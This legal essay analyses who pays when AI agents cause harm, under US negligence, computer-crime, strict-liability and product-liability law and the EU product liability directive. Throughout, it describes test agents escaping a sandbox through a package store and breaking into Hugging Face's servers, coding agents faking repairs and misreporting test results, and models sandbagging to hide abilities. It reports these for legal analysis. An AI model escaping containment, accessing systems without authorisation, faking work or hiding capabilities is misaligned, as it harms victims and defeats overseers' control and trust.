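Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much more readily than their money. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the resulting delay. The US Supreme Court refused to make the dock pay for that loss because the ship belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender lost money by relying on them. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim.

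Courts worry that one mistake can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people. They do compensate financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property, such as a shop's lost sales after a fire. They also make exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship, for example because the defendant invited the claimant to rely on its advice.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits this rule badly. The victim has to investigate, replace credentials and check its systems, and it may lose customers, but copying a private file leaves the original in place. A court could find that OpenAI was careless at every stage and still award nothing for these costs.

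In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent mass emails to Intel's staff through the company's system had not trespassed on its computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired their working. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI's agents did far more, since they ran their own code on its servers and gained administrator-level control. But trespass requires an intentional act, and OpenAI's staff did not mean to enter those servers.

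Unlike most victims, Hugging Face may have a way around the rule. OpenAI was its customer, so the two companies presumably had a contract. If the contract forbade unauthorised access, Hugging Face could sue for breach of contract to recover its financial losses, unless it also limited OpenAI's liability.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the kind of loss that negligence law leaves out. It makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and lets some victims sue. The losses it covers include the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in and restoring systems, and a victim can usually sue once those losses reach $5,000 in a year.

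Intent is the obstacle, because the Act punishes intentional access to a computer, not carelessness. The agents plainly set out to get into Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of it before 20 July. Law firms cited by Independent Tribune say no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program rather than a person causes an intrusion. A court could treat the agents' purpose as the company's, but that would be a bold step under a criminal statute.

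A recent ruling does little to help Hugging Face. On 5 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity, an AI search company, had broken the Act. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agents had covertly entered private customer accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, and no user had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The decision therefore doesn't settle how the Act applies when an agent breaks in on its own initiative.

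### Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should close this gap by widening the duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. In one of his examples, which is close to the Hugging Face case, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A court could use the Act's ban on unauthorised access to define what the developer must guard against. If the agent's conduct resembled that crime, carelessness by the developer would be enough for liability.

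He would extend the duty to some emotional harm in the same way. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress, negligence law usually provides no compensation, because it covers distress only in narrow circumstances, such as seeing a close relative killed. A general duty to avoid distressing users would go too far. Some people grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and few would want courts to compensate them. Limiting the duty to conduct that would be seriously wrongful if a person did it would exclude such claims.

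Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for the change. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and the people who deal with their agents depend on the developers' care. A developer also made the agent, so it is more closely tied to the agent's wrong than an employer is to an employee's. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded outsiders. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known he was likely to commit fraud. The loss was purely financial, as a dissenting judge pointed out. OpenAI was in a similar position after 5 July, because it knew what its agents had already done to Artifactory.

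The wider duty would also cover some reward hacking in ordinary use. Suppose an agent fakes a repair to a payroll program and reports that the repair works. A programmer who knowingly did this could be liable for fraud, so a business that reasonably relied on the report might recover its losses from the agent's developer, if the developer was careless. If the agent had only made a mistake, the business would still have no negligence claim.

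Ramakrishnan describes a duty about *releasing* agents, so a court would have to extend it to a developer that loses control of one during a test, though his reasons support that extension. A more serious problem is that Congress chose to require intent. A judge may hesitate to make companies pay for carelessly failing to prevent conduct that the statute covers only when someone intends it, and may prefer to leave the change to legislators.

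### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Even if developers owe a duty of care, victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule to address this. If a model does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, or violates a clear expectation of safety, that alone would be enough evidence of the developer's carelessness for the case to reach a jury. The jury could still find for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

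The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody was careless, because barrels don't usually fall otherwise. Ramakrishnan adds the practical reason that victims may have trouble finding expert witnesses, since much of the expertise needed to challenge a developer belongs to people who have worked for one or depend on one for access to models.

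The inference of carelessness is more convincing for a break-out than for ordinary reward hacking, such as faking a repair. Anthropic's own view that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents suggests that somebody made a mistake. But if even careful developers can't stop models from faking repairs, one faked repair is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless.

The rule would probably matter less in a suit against OpenAI, which has published a detailed chronology, than in one against Meta, which has disclosed much less.

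That contrast also shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits. Anthropic searched for break-ins, and what it found could now support claims against it, while a developer that never searches its records may never face a claim. Ramakrishnan concedes that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing harm, and he wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check. He also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause. But those damages would require a successful lawsuit, so a victim who never learned of the break-in would still get nothing.

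## The view that testing powerful models is an abnormally dangerous activity

If a jury decided that OpenAI had tested its models with reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail and Hugging Face would bear its own losses. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the tester should pay anyway. He compares advanced AI with blasting. A tunnel builder who uses dynamite can take every precaution and still throw debris somewhere unexpected, so the law makes the builder pay for the damage regardless of the care taken.

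Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote his piece about a week after OpenAI's announcement. He starts from developers' own statements that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that no guardrail is perfect. Some risk to other people's computers therefore remains whatever the tester does. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the user who runs it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the whole loss from either. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both hosted the model and ran it.

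### The legal tests

Courts call work like blasting an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro uses the older term, "ultrahazardous". Section 519 of the *Restatement (Second)*, as quoted in vLex's *Section 39 Ultra-Hazardous Activity* (2012), makes someone who carries on such an activity liable for harm to another's "person, land or chattels" (movable property), even if they took "the utmost care".

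The victim still has to prove causation. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, which Open Casebook reprints, the Dyers said that blasting had damaged their property. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability but sent the case back because the parties disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage. The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous, according to *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007). For example, a laboratory wouldn't be strictly liable to a visitor who tripped over a cable during a hacking test.

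Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or movable property
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the place is inappropriate for the activity
- how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

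Judge Richard Posner illustrated the factors that make an activity abnormally dangerous with *Guille v. Swan*, an 1822 New York case. A hot-air balloonist crashed in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crops. He had to pay for the damage. Ballooning was risky, and nobody yet knew how to make it safe. The harm was small, but it could have been serious if he had landed on the crowd. Few people flew balloons, a crowded city was a bad place to do it, and it had little value beyond recreation.

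The list has no scoring system. Judge Pearson's separate opinion in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.* would not impose strict liability merely because the risk was high and the likely harm great.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm has a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and must not be one of common usage. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a course handout, asks students to apply this test to a farmer who burns off straw, where the fires escape about 10% of the time whatever precautions the farmer takes.

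### A hacking test under the six factors

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on hacking tasks with the model's production safeguards turned off. The model runs in a sandbox whose only link to the outside is a store of software packages like the one OpenAI used.

The risk that the model will escape and attack someone is substantial. In the AI Security Institute's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is close to the farmer's figure. But the institute had deliberately left internet access open, so 8% is not the rate for careful testing. Section 520 also refers to harm to people, land or movable property, but the 2026 incidents mostly exposed data.

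To argue that the potential harm is severe, the plaintiff could use Posner's point about the balloon, that a court should consider what might have happened. On that reasoning, a model that can take over Hugging Face's servers might also take over a hospital's. The developer would answer that no model has done so, and the plaintiff would need an expert to show that such an attack was a realistic outcome of the test.

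OpenAI's experience supports both sides of the dispute over whether care can make testing safe. The agents got out through a flaw that nobody had discovered, but the company could have disconnected the package store altogether.

The common-usage factor favours the plaintiff, because only a handful of laboratories run hacking tests on unreleased frontier models. Explosives are not in common usage, according to an opinion about an explosion, reproduced by Justia, because comparatively few people handle them, even though much construction depends on them. Porcaro's proposal also covers the ordinary use of AI, where this factor would weigh against him because so many businesses now use it. The factor could also favour the plaintiff less in testing cases if universities begin running such tests on open models.

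For a hacking test, the relevant "place" is the network. Running the test on a machine that can reach the internet is a little like ballooning over a city when open country is available. The developer could reply that some tests need a connection, for example to download tools.

The factor that most favors the developer is the value of the activity, because these tests show what a model can do before anyone releases it. This factor may not be decisive, since using explosives is also valuable and is still treated as abnormally dangerous.

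A plaintiff might prefer section 20, which doesn't mention value or place. But it applies only if the risk remains high even when *everyone* takes reasonable care, and "everyone" could include the victims. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through exposed credentials and flaws in its software, and a developer would argue that the risk is much smaller when potential targets secure their systems. Even if strict liability applied, section 25 would reduce a careless victim's compensation according to its share of responsibility.

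### What strict liability would add

The rule applies to an activity, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI never sold its prototype. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, and OpenAI has already said publicly that they did. Hugging Face would not have to propose a better design or explain why the model attacked.

Strict liability would matter most against a developer that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Courts have considered lost evidence before. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, a Washington court imposed strict liability for transporting gasoline after a tanker exploded, and Posner later noted that the explosion had destroyed any evidence of carelessness. A model's transcripts usually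 survive, so a court could order the developer to produce them instead of imposing strict liability.

Gabriel Weil makes a different argument in Noema. When a driver hits someone, a court deciding negligence asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, without asking whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider that question itself, because it pays even for accidents that care doesn't prevent.

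As a hypothetical example, suppose a hacking test is worth $15,000 to a laboratory but still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage after every reasonable precaution. The expected loss is $20,000. Under negligence law, the laboratory owes nothing after an accident if it took those precautions, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the damage despite its precautions. The test would then cost it $5,000 more than it gains on average, so it would drop the test or look for a safer way to run it.

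A comment on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* adds that negligence can discourage developers from studying their models' dangers, because a record showing that they knew of a risk helps to prove carelessness. Strict liability removes that reason not to look, though developers would still be tempted to keep quiet about a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed.

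### The limit to physical harm

Both Restatements limit the rule to physical harm of some kind, which Porcaro concedes is a difficulty. He thinks courts might extend the rule, especially where an attack on computers also causes injury or property damage. If an agent opened the valves at a chemical plant, courts would need to extend it only slightly. Hugging Face's losses were mostly stolen data and staff time, so it would probably recover no more under this rule than in negligence.

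Porcaro's better answer is that state legislatures can change the rule. A statute could define harm to include the cost of investigating a break-in, so judges would not have to rewrite a doctrine they built around explosions and escaped chemicals.

### Whether courts would apply the rule to useful technology

Ryan Calo told Axios that, as the law stands, judges who think AI benefits society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable. His prediction fits courts' general reluctance to call activities abnormally dangerous. Guidance from the Illinois Courts lists activities that judges have refused to put in that category, including the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

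Calo was speaking about AI makers in general. A plaintiff could make a narrower claim that covers only hacking tests run with the safeguards off, and a judge could accept it without calling every chatbot dangerous.

The economic version of the objection is harder to answer. If the $15,000 test also gives the public $50,000 worth of warning about the model, somebody should run it, but strict liability still leads the laboratory to drop it. Ramakrishnan suggests that liability has probably driven vaccines from the market in this way. He also quotes the traditional reply from *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case, that a dangerous machine whose earnings can't cover the damage it does "ought to be suppressed".

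That reply works only if the owner's earnings reflect the machine's full value, which they don't in safety testing. A government could pay for the tests, which would be easier than subsidising every useful chatbot answer. A legislature could also apply strict liability to both testing and releasing a model. A developer that skipped a test would then be liable for harm from any flaw the test would have caught.

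### Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid

The most difficult precedent for Porcaro's view arose from an accident in January 1979, when a railway car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, at a rail yard near Chicago. American Cyanamid had filled the car. About 3,000 residents had to leave, though nobody was hurt. The state ordered the railroad that owned the yard to clean up the leak, which cost almost $1 million, and the railroad sued Cyanamid.

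The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, reasoning that care could not completely eliminate the risk of a spill. In 1990 the Seventh Circuit reversed in an opinion by Posner. He began with the question of care because he thought strict liability was for accidents that negligence law can't adequately control. The leak "was caused by carelessness", he wrote, and the danger from a well-maintained tank car was negligible.

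Hacking tests would easily qualify under the trial judge's reading, since no sandbox is perfect. Posner's reading is much harder for a plaintiff to satisfy. It was a prediction about Illinois law and doesn't bind a California court, but Sykes says American law schools teach the opinion as standard material.

Posner also doubted that chemical shipments could avoid cities, because the main rail hubs are in them. A laboratory can move a test to an isolated machine much more easily than a shipper can avoid a city. This helps the plaintiff argue that the test was run in an inappropriate place, but it may weaken the argument that reasonable care could not have made the test safe. If isolation is easy and effective, a reasonable tester would already use it, and negligence law would be enough.

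Sykes agrees with the outcome but would have preferred to reach it on the ground that the railroad was part of the same activity and had accepted the risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so that reasoning would not defeat its claim.

### Anthropic's statement about isolation

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This counts against Porcaro's view because it closely resembles Posner's reasoning about the tank car. Someone left a connection open, and ordinary care would have prevented that. That testers keep making this mistake doesn't help a plaintiff much either, since each instance is still a failure to take ordinary care.

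A developer would have to be careful about using this argument to defeat strict liability, because it would help the victim to prove negligence.

Anthropic's statement also describes only its own incidents. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its agents twice found a way out through unknown flaws in the package store. That is better evidence of a risk that survives precautions, at least when a test needs some connection to other systems. A plaintiff would have to show that the connection was necessary and that monitoring could not have stopped the agents in time. It would be difficult to show that monitoring could not have worked, because OpenAI's agents were online for three days before the break-in. On the present evidence, a court that followed Posner would probably apply negligence law to both companies' cases.

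### Bills that would impose liability without fault

Rhode Island's House bill 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), is the closest fit to the 2026 incidents. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system causes injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it. A jury could presume that the system had the intent a person behaving that way would have had.

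The bill would probably cover gaming such as the boiler agent's faked repair, but it would give the developer a complete defence if the agent had tried honestly and competently and failed. It has an odd gap for tests, though, because the strict rule doesn't apply if the *user's* negligence led to the conduct, and a developer that tests its own model is arguably the user. A careless tester might then escape the strict rule, leaving the victim to sue for negligence.

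In April, the bill was still before the House Judiciary Committee and had seen no action since its introduction on 27 February, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026). In March 2025, a Senate committee had held a predecessor for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models to be abnormally dangerous activities. It is a model bill for states to adopt, and no legislator appears to have introduced it. It would apply only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would almost certainly not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

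New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. In mid-November, the bill was still in the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A company hacked during a test is not a chatbot's user, so the bill would do little to help it.

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act includes strict liability but still requires a defective product (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Two proposals from October 2026 deal more directly with agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third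 parties to sue developers, though that by itself would not make developers liable without fault (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

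An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI would move the law in the opposite direction, protecting developers unless they caused a disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior told Fortune (2026) in April that this standard is not common for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities.

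## The European Union's answer: a defect without proof of a better design

The tenant scalded by the boiler would have a simpler claim in the European Union than in most American states. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. Its rules are due to take effect on 9 December 2026, replacing a directive from 1985. The tenant would have to show that the product was unsafe, but not that anyone could have designed a better one. The directive would help a company much less if a model hacked it during a test.

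### When and where the rules apply

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May from 9 December, an error in the original text. Models already on sale in the EU stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if a developer modifies an old model so heavily that it creates a new or greater hazard, the law may treat it as a new product, covered by the directive, from the date of the change.

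All 27 member states must have a national law implementing the directive in place by 9 December. Several will probably miss the deadline. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is further behind. Consultation on its draft ran until 12 November, and parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a state is late, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and would have to rely on the old national law or sue the state for the delay.

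### Software as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A tenant in Munich would therefore not face the argument that software is not a product, which could defeat a claim in Ohio because a product there must be tangible.

Information is not a product, however, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. This resembles the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its characters' words. The code in the boiler counts as a product because it causes damage by running. A chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine is harder to classify, since software produces the advice but the user is harmed by reading and following it.

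The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply non-commercially. If a university gave away a model and a company sold a product built with it, the company would be liable under the directive but the university would not.

### Defect judged by the safety people may expect

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use it. The listed factors do not include a reasonable alternative design, which the *Restatement (Third)* requires for a design defect. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. The tenant could still point to a rival agent that cheats less, but only as evidence of how much safety people are entitled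 to expect.

The EU test resembles the American consumer expectations test but gives developers less protection when a fault is well known. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it wouldn't matter much that professional programmers know coding agents sometimes cheat. A warning also can't excuse an otherwise defective product, so a developer could not avoid liability by printing a notice that its agent may fake test results.

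It is harder to say how much cheating the public must tolerate, because the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. If an agent fakes one repair in 1,000, its developer could argue that nobody is entitled to perfect software and that human programmers cut corners too. The tenant could answer that people are entitled to expect a tool to fail openly, however often it fails. The directive does require courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the program that shuts off an overheating boiler has that purpose.

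One successful claim could also make the next one easier. A court may find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same production series has already been proved defective. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so later victims would argue that all the copies form one series. The developer might reply that customers run the model with different instructions and safeguards, so it could be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

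The test concerns safety, not whether a product does its job well. An agent that fakes a repair to a payroll program is a bad product, but the directive doesn't make its developer pay for the resulting wage errors. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

### Products that develop unexpected behaviour

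Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Recital 32, one of the numbered explanations before the directive's articles, goes further and would keep a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a product it designed "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The tenant's lawyer would quote this against a developer who said that nobody had programmed the agent to cheat.

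The developer could point out that recitals help judges interpret the articles but don't create rights by themselves. It could add that this passage follows a sentence about learning after release, whereas the habit of faking results usually forms during training, before any customer has the agent.

The second reply may not help the developer much. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. If the habit was already in the weights by then, this defence fails even without recital 32. If the habit developed later through an update or continued learning, the developer remains liable as long as the software is still under its control. Recital 32 helps the tenant mainly through its premise that people may legitimately expect algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

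### Court-ordered disclosure

The tenant has no access to the developer's training records, and courts in some EU countries have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The tenant might present the ten memorised answers in the boiler's code and the agent's report that all tests had passed. The court could then order the developer to produce its transcript of the repair and its records of similar cheating during training.

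Such an order can require a party to compile scattered records into a new document that a judge can understand. Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order such documents (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Finland, by contrast, would limit orders to how a party presents existing evidence and would not enforce them with fines.

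A developer that fails to disclose the evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. It can object that a request is disproportionate or would reveal trade secrets, as many developers probably would if asked about their training environments. The court could then restrict who may see the documents instead of refusing the request.

The tenant may still be unable to get some useful evidence. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so national law would decide whether the tenant could obtain an outside evaluator's test results. It's also unclear whether a duty to disclose existing evidence includes a duty to rerun the model on the boiler program, though a rerun may be what the tenant's expert most needs.

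### When a court presumes a defect or its effect

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. This presumption works much like the American malfunction doctrine, and it would probably cover a boiler that doesn't shut off. It fits the agent less well, because nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent inserts ten answers and reports success.

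A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption in article 10(4) matters most for AI. It applies if, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

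Suppose a national court normally requires about 90% certainty, and the tenant's expert can show only a 60% chance that the agent had a dangerous tendency to cheat. On these invented figures, the tenant would lose under the usual standard but might win with the presumption, although the directive attaches no percentage to "likely". The tenant also doesn't need to identify the training environment in which the agent learned to cheat, because the required link is between the defect and the scald.

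The developer can dispute that the difficulties are excessive. It could disclose a complete and readable transcript of the repair and argue that the tenant no longer needs special help. That would be risky, since the transcript might show the agent deciding to fake the result.

National laws could also make this presumption easier to invoke in some countries than in others. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive doesn't expressly allow this threshold to vary, so courts may have to decide whether states can change it.

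### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew.

The defence looks weak for ordinary reward hacking. The AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on cheating in 2026, so a developer that releases a coding agent in 2027 could hardly argue that, given the state of knowledge, no one could have known the agent might fake a repair.

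The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether anyone could foresee each accident it might cause. If the defect is a tendency to satisfy tests without fixing faults, the developer can't establish the defence merely by showing that nobody could have predicted this particular fake in this particular boiler program. The defence also fails if the developer knew of the tendency but couldn't remove it. The cost of removing it might excuse the design under the American risk-utility test, but this defence covers only defects that were impossible to discover.

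The timing may also hurt developers. The directive treats a product as under its manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it, as it normally can with a model that customers use over the internet. Under recital 52, the relevant scientific knowledge is what was available during that whole period. A paper published after release could therefore count against a developer that kept offering the model unchanged. However, the article also mentions the date of release, and a developer would argue that this date applies.

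The defence is most likely to succeed in cases of sandbagging. If a model deliberately hides a dangerous ability and the best available methods fail to reveal it, the developer has a real argument that nobody could have discovered the defect. Knowing that models can sometimes sandbag doesn't enable a developer to catch one that is doing so. The claimant would need to show that some accessible technique, such as examining the model's internal activity, could have revealed the problem. Formally, though, the burden is on the developer, and it is difficult to prove that no technique anywhere would have worked.

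The outcome may also depend on the country. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other states are keeping the defence, according to Freeman and colleagues, but Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law already does. If a model concealed a defect from every known test, a person it injured in Finland could still recover damages, while one injured in Germany might not.

### A company hacked during a test

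Suppose that in 2027 a developer tests an unreleased model, and the model breaks into the computer systems of a software company in Munich. It copies customers' private files and deletes some of the company's records. The company spends €300,000 investigating and repairing the damage.

The company would almost certainly have no claim under the directive, for several independent reasons. The developer has a defence if it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. The company could argue that the test put the model into service, because "putting into service" can cover the first commercial use of an unsold product, and the definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that makes a product for its own use. But that use must occur in the EU, which would exclude a test run in California. Even if the test ran in the EU, the developer would argue that it was still making the product.

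More fundamentally, the directive gives only natural persons, meaning human beings, a right to compensation. A company can sometimes take over an injured person's claim, as an insurer may after paying for treatment, but it can't claim for its own losses. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. So the Munich company would have no claim even if the model that attacked it had already been on sale.

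The customers whose files the model copied are natural persons, but they would also struggle to claim under the directive. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal data but not a leak, which they would have to pursue under data protection law. If the model had deleted a customer's family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them, but the customer would still have to overcome the defence that the model was never on the market.

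### What national fault law leaves, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive doesn't affect other claims under national law, so the Munich company could sue the tester for carelessness. It would have to prove fault without the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions. EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, and countries differ on which losses a careless defendant must pay for.

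France's civil code makes anyone whose fault causes damage pay for it, with no general exclusion for purely financial loss. A French company could therefore seek the cost of its investigation if it could prove that the tester's carelessness caused the break-in. Germany's main negligence provision is narrower. It protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so the Munich company would have a stronger claim for the deleted records than for staff time spent investigating copied files. It could also rely on a statute meant to protect victims like itself, but the German crimes of spying on and altering data require intent. Hugging Face faces a similar obstacle under the American computer crime statute.

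A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped such companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. According to *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), the directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. A hacked company would have argued that a developer running its own model in a test was an operator. National law would still have determined which kinds of loss the company could recover, so the directive would probably have helped more in France than in Germany.

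The 2026 break-ins have revived the debate. In an interview published in October, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Later that month, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

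Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act may make another break-in less likely, but the Munich company would still have to cover the €300,000 itself unless it could prove fault.

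## Whether a safer design was available

In Munich, the tenant scalded by the boiler could win without describing a safer coding agent. In most American states, the tenant would probably need an expert to describe one, show that it would have prevented the scald and say what it would have cost. A company hacked during a test would need similar evidence, because a negligence claim also depends on a precaution the tester could have taken but didn't.

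### What a claimant must show

Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* asks for a reasonable alternative design whose omission made the product "not reasonably safe", in the wording quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. In practice, a claimant has to establish four things:

- The alternative was feasible at the relevant time, which in most states is when the maker sold the product.
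- It would have prevented or reduced this claimant's harm.
- Its cost was reasonable for the danger it removed.
- It would not have made the product so much less useful that the change wasn't worth making.

Twerski and Henderson's *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) explains that the section's drafters meant it to put the Learned Hand test into plain words. They left out the words "negligence" and "fault" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. So evidence about cost and effect that supports a design claim against the maker of a coding agent would also support a negligence claim over a careless test.

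Courts compare the product with a safer version of the same kind of product. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never condemned a whole category of products because its total dangers exceed its total benefits. The tenant can therefore argue that this coding agent should have been built differently, but not that coding agents are too dangerous to sell.

That limit also weakens the developer's best theoretical defence, which is that reward hacking is, in Wang and Huang's words, "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The claimant only needs a design that *reduces* it. In Wang and Huang's model, if better training lowered λ, the pull of the score, from 0.4 to 0.2, an unmeasured aspect of the work would keep 80% of its proper weight instead of 60%. They also argue that a developer can work out before release which aspects of a task its scoring will distort most,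 so a claimant could say the developer should at least have done that calculation.

The theory helps the developer more on the question of cost. Increasing an agent's tools from ten to twenty raises the number of tool pairs that may need checking from 45 to 190, so the developer could argue that thorough checking soon becomes too expensive. The tenant could answer that an agent doesn't need twenty tools to repair a boiler program.

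Scholars disagree about how often courts require proof of a safer alternative design. Twerski and Henderson found that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only with plausible proof of one. Sharkey, writing fifteen years later, thinks few courts strictly require it. Twerski and Henderson were defending a rule they had drafted, but the disagreement may also be partly about what counts as requiring an alternative. A court can leave an alternative out of the formal elements of a claim and still dismiss cases that lack one, so a claimant would be unwise to go to trial without one.

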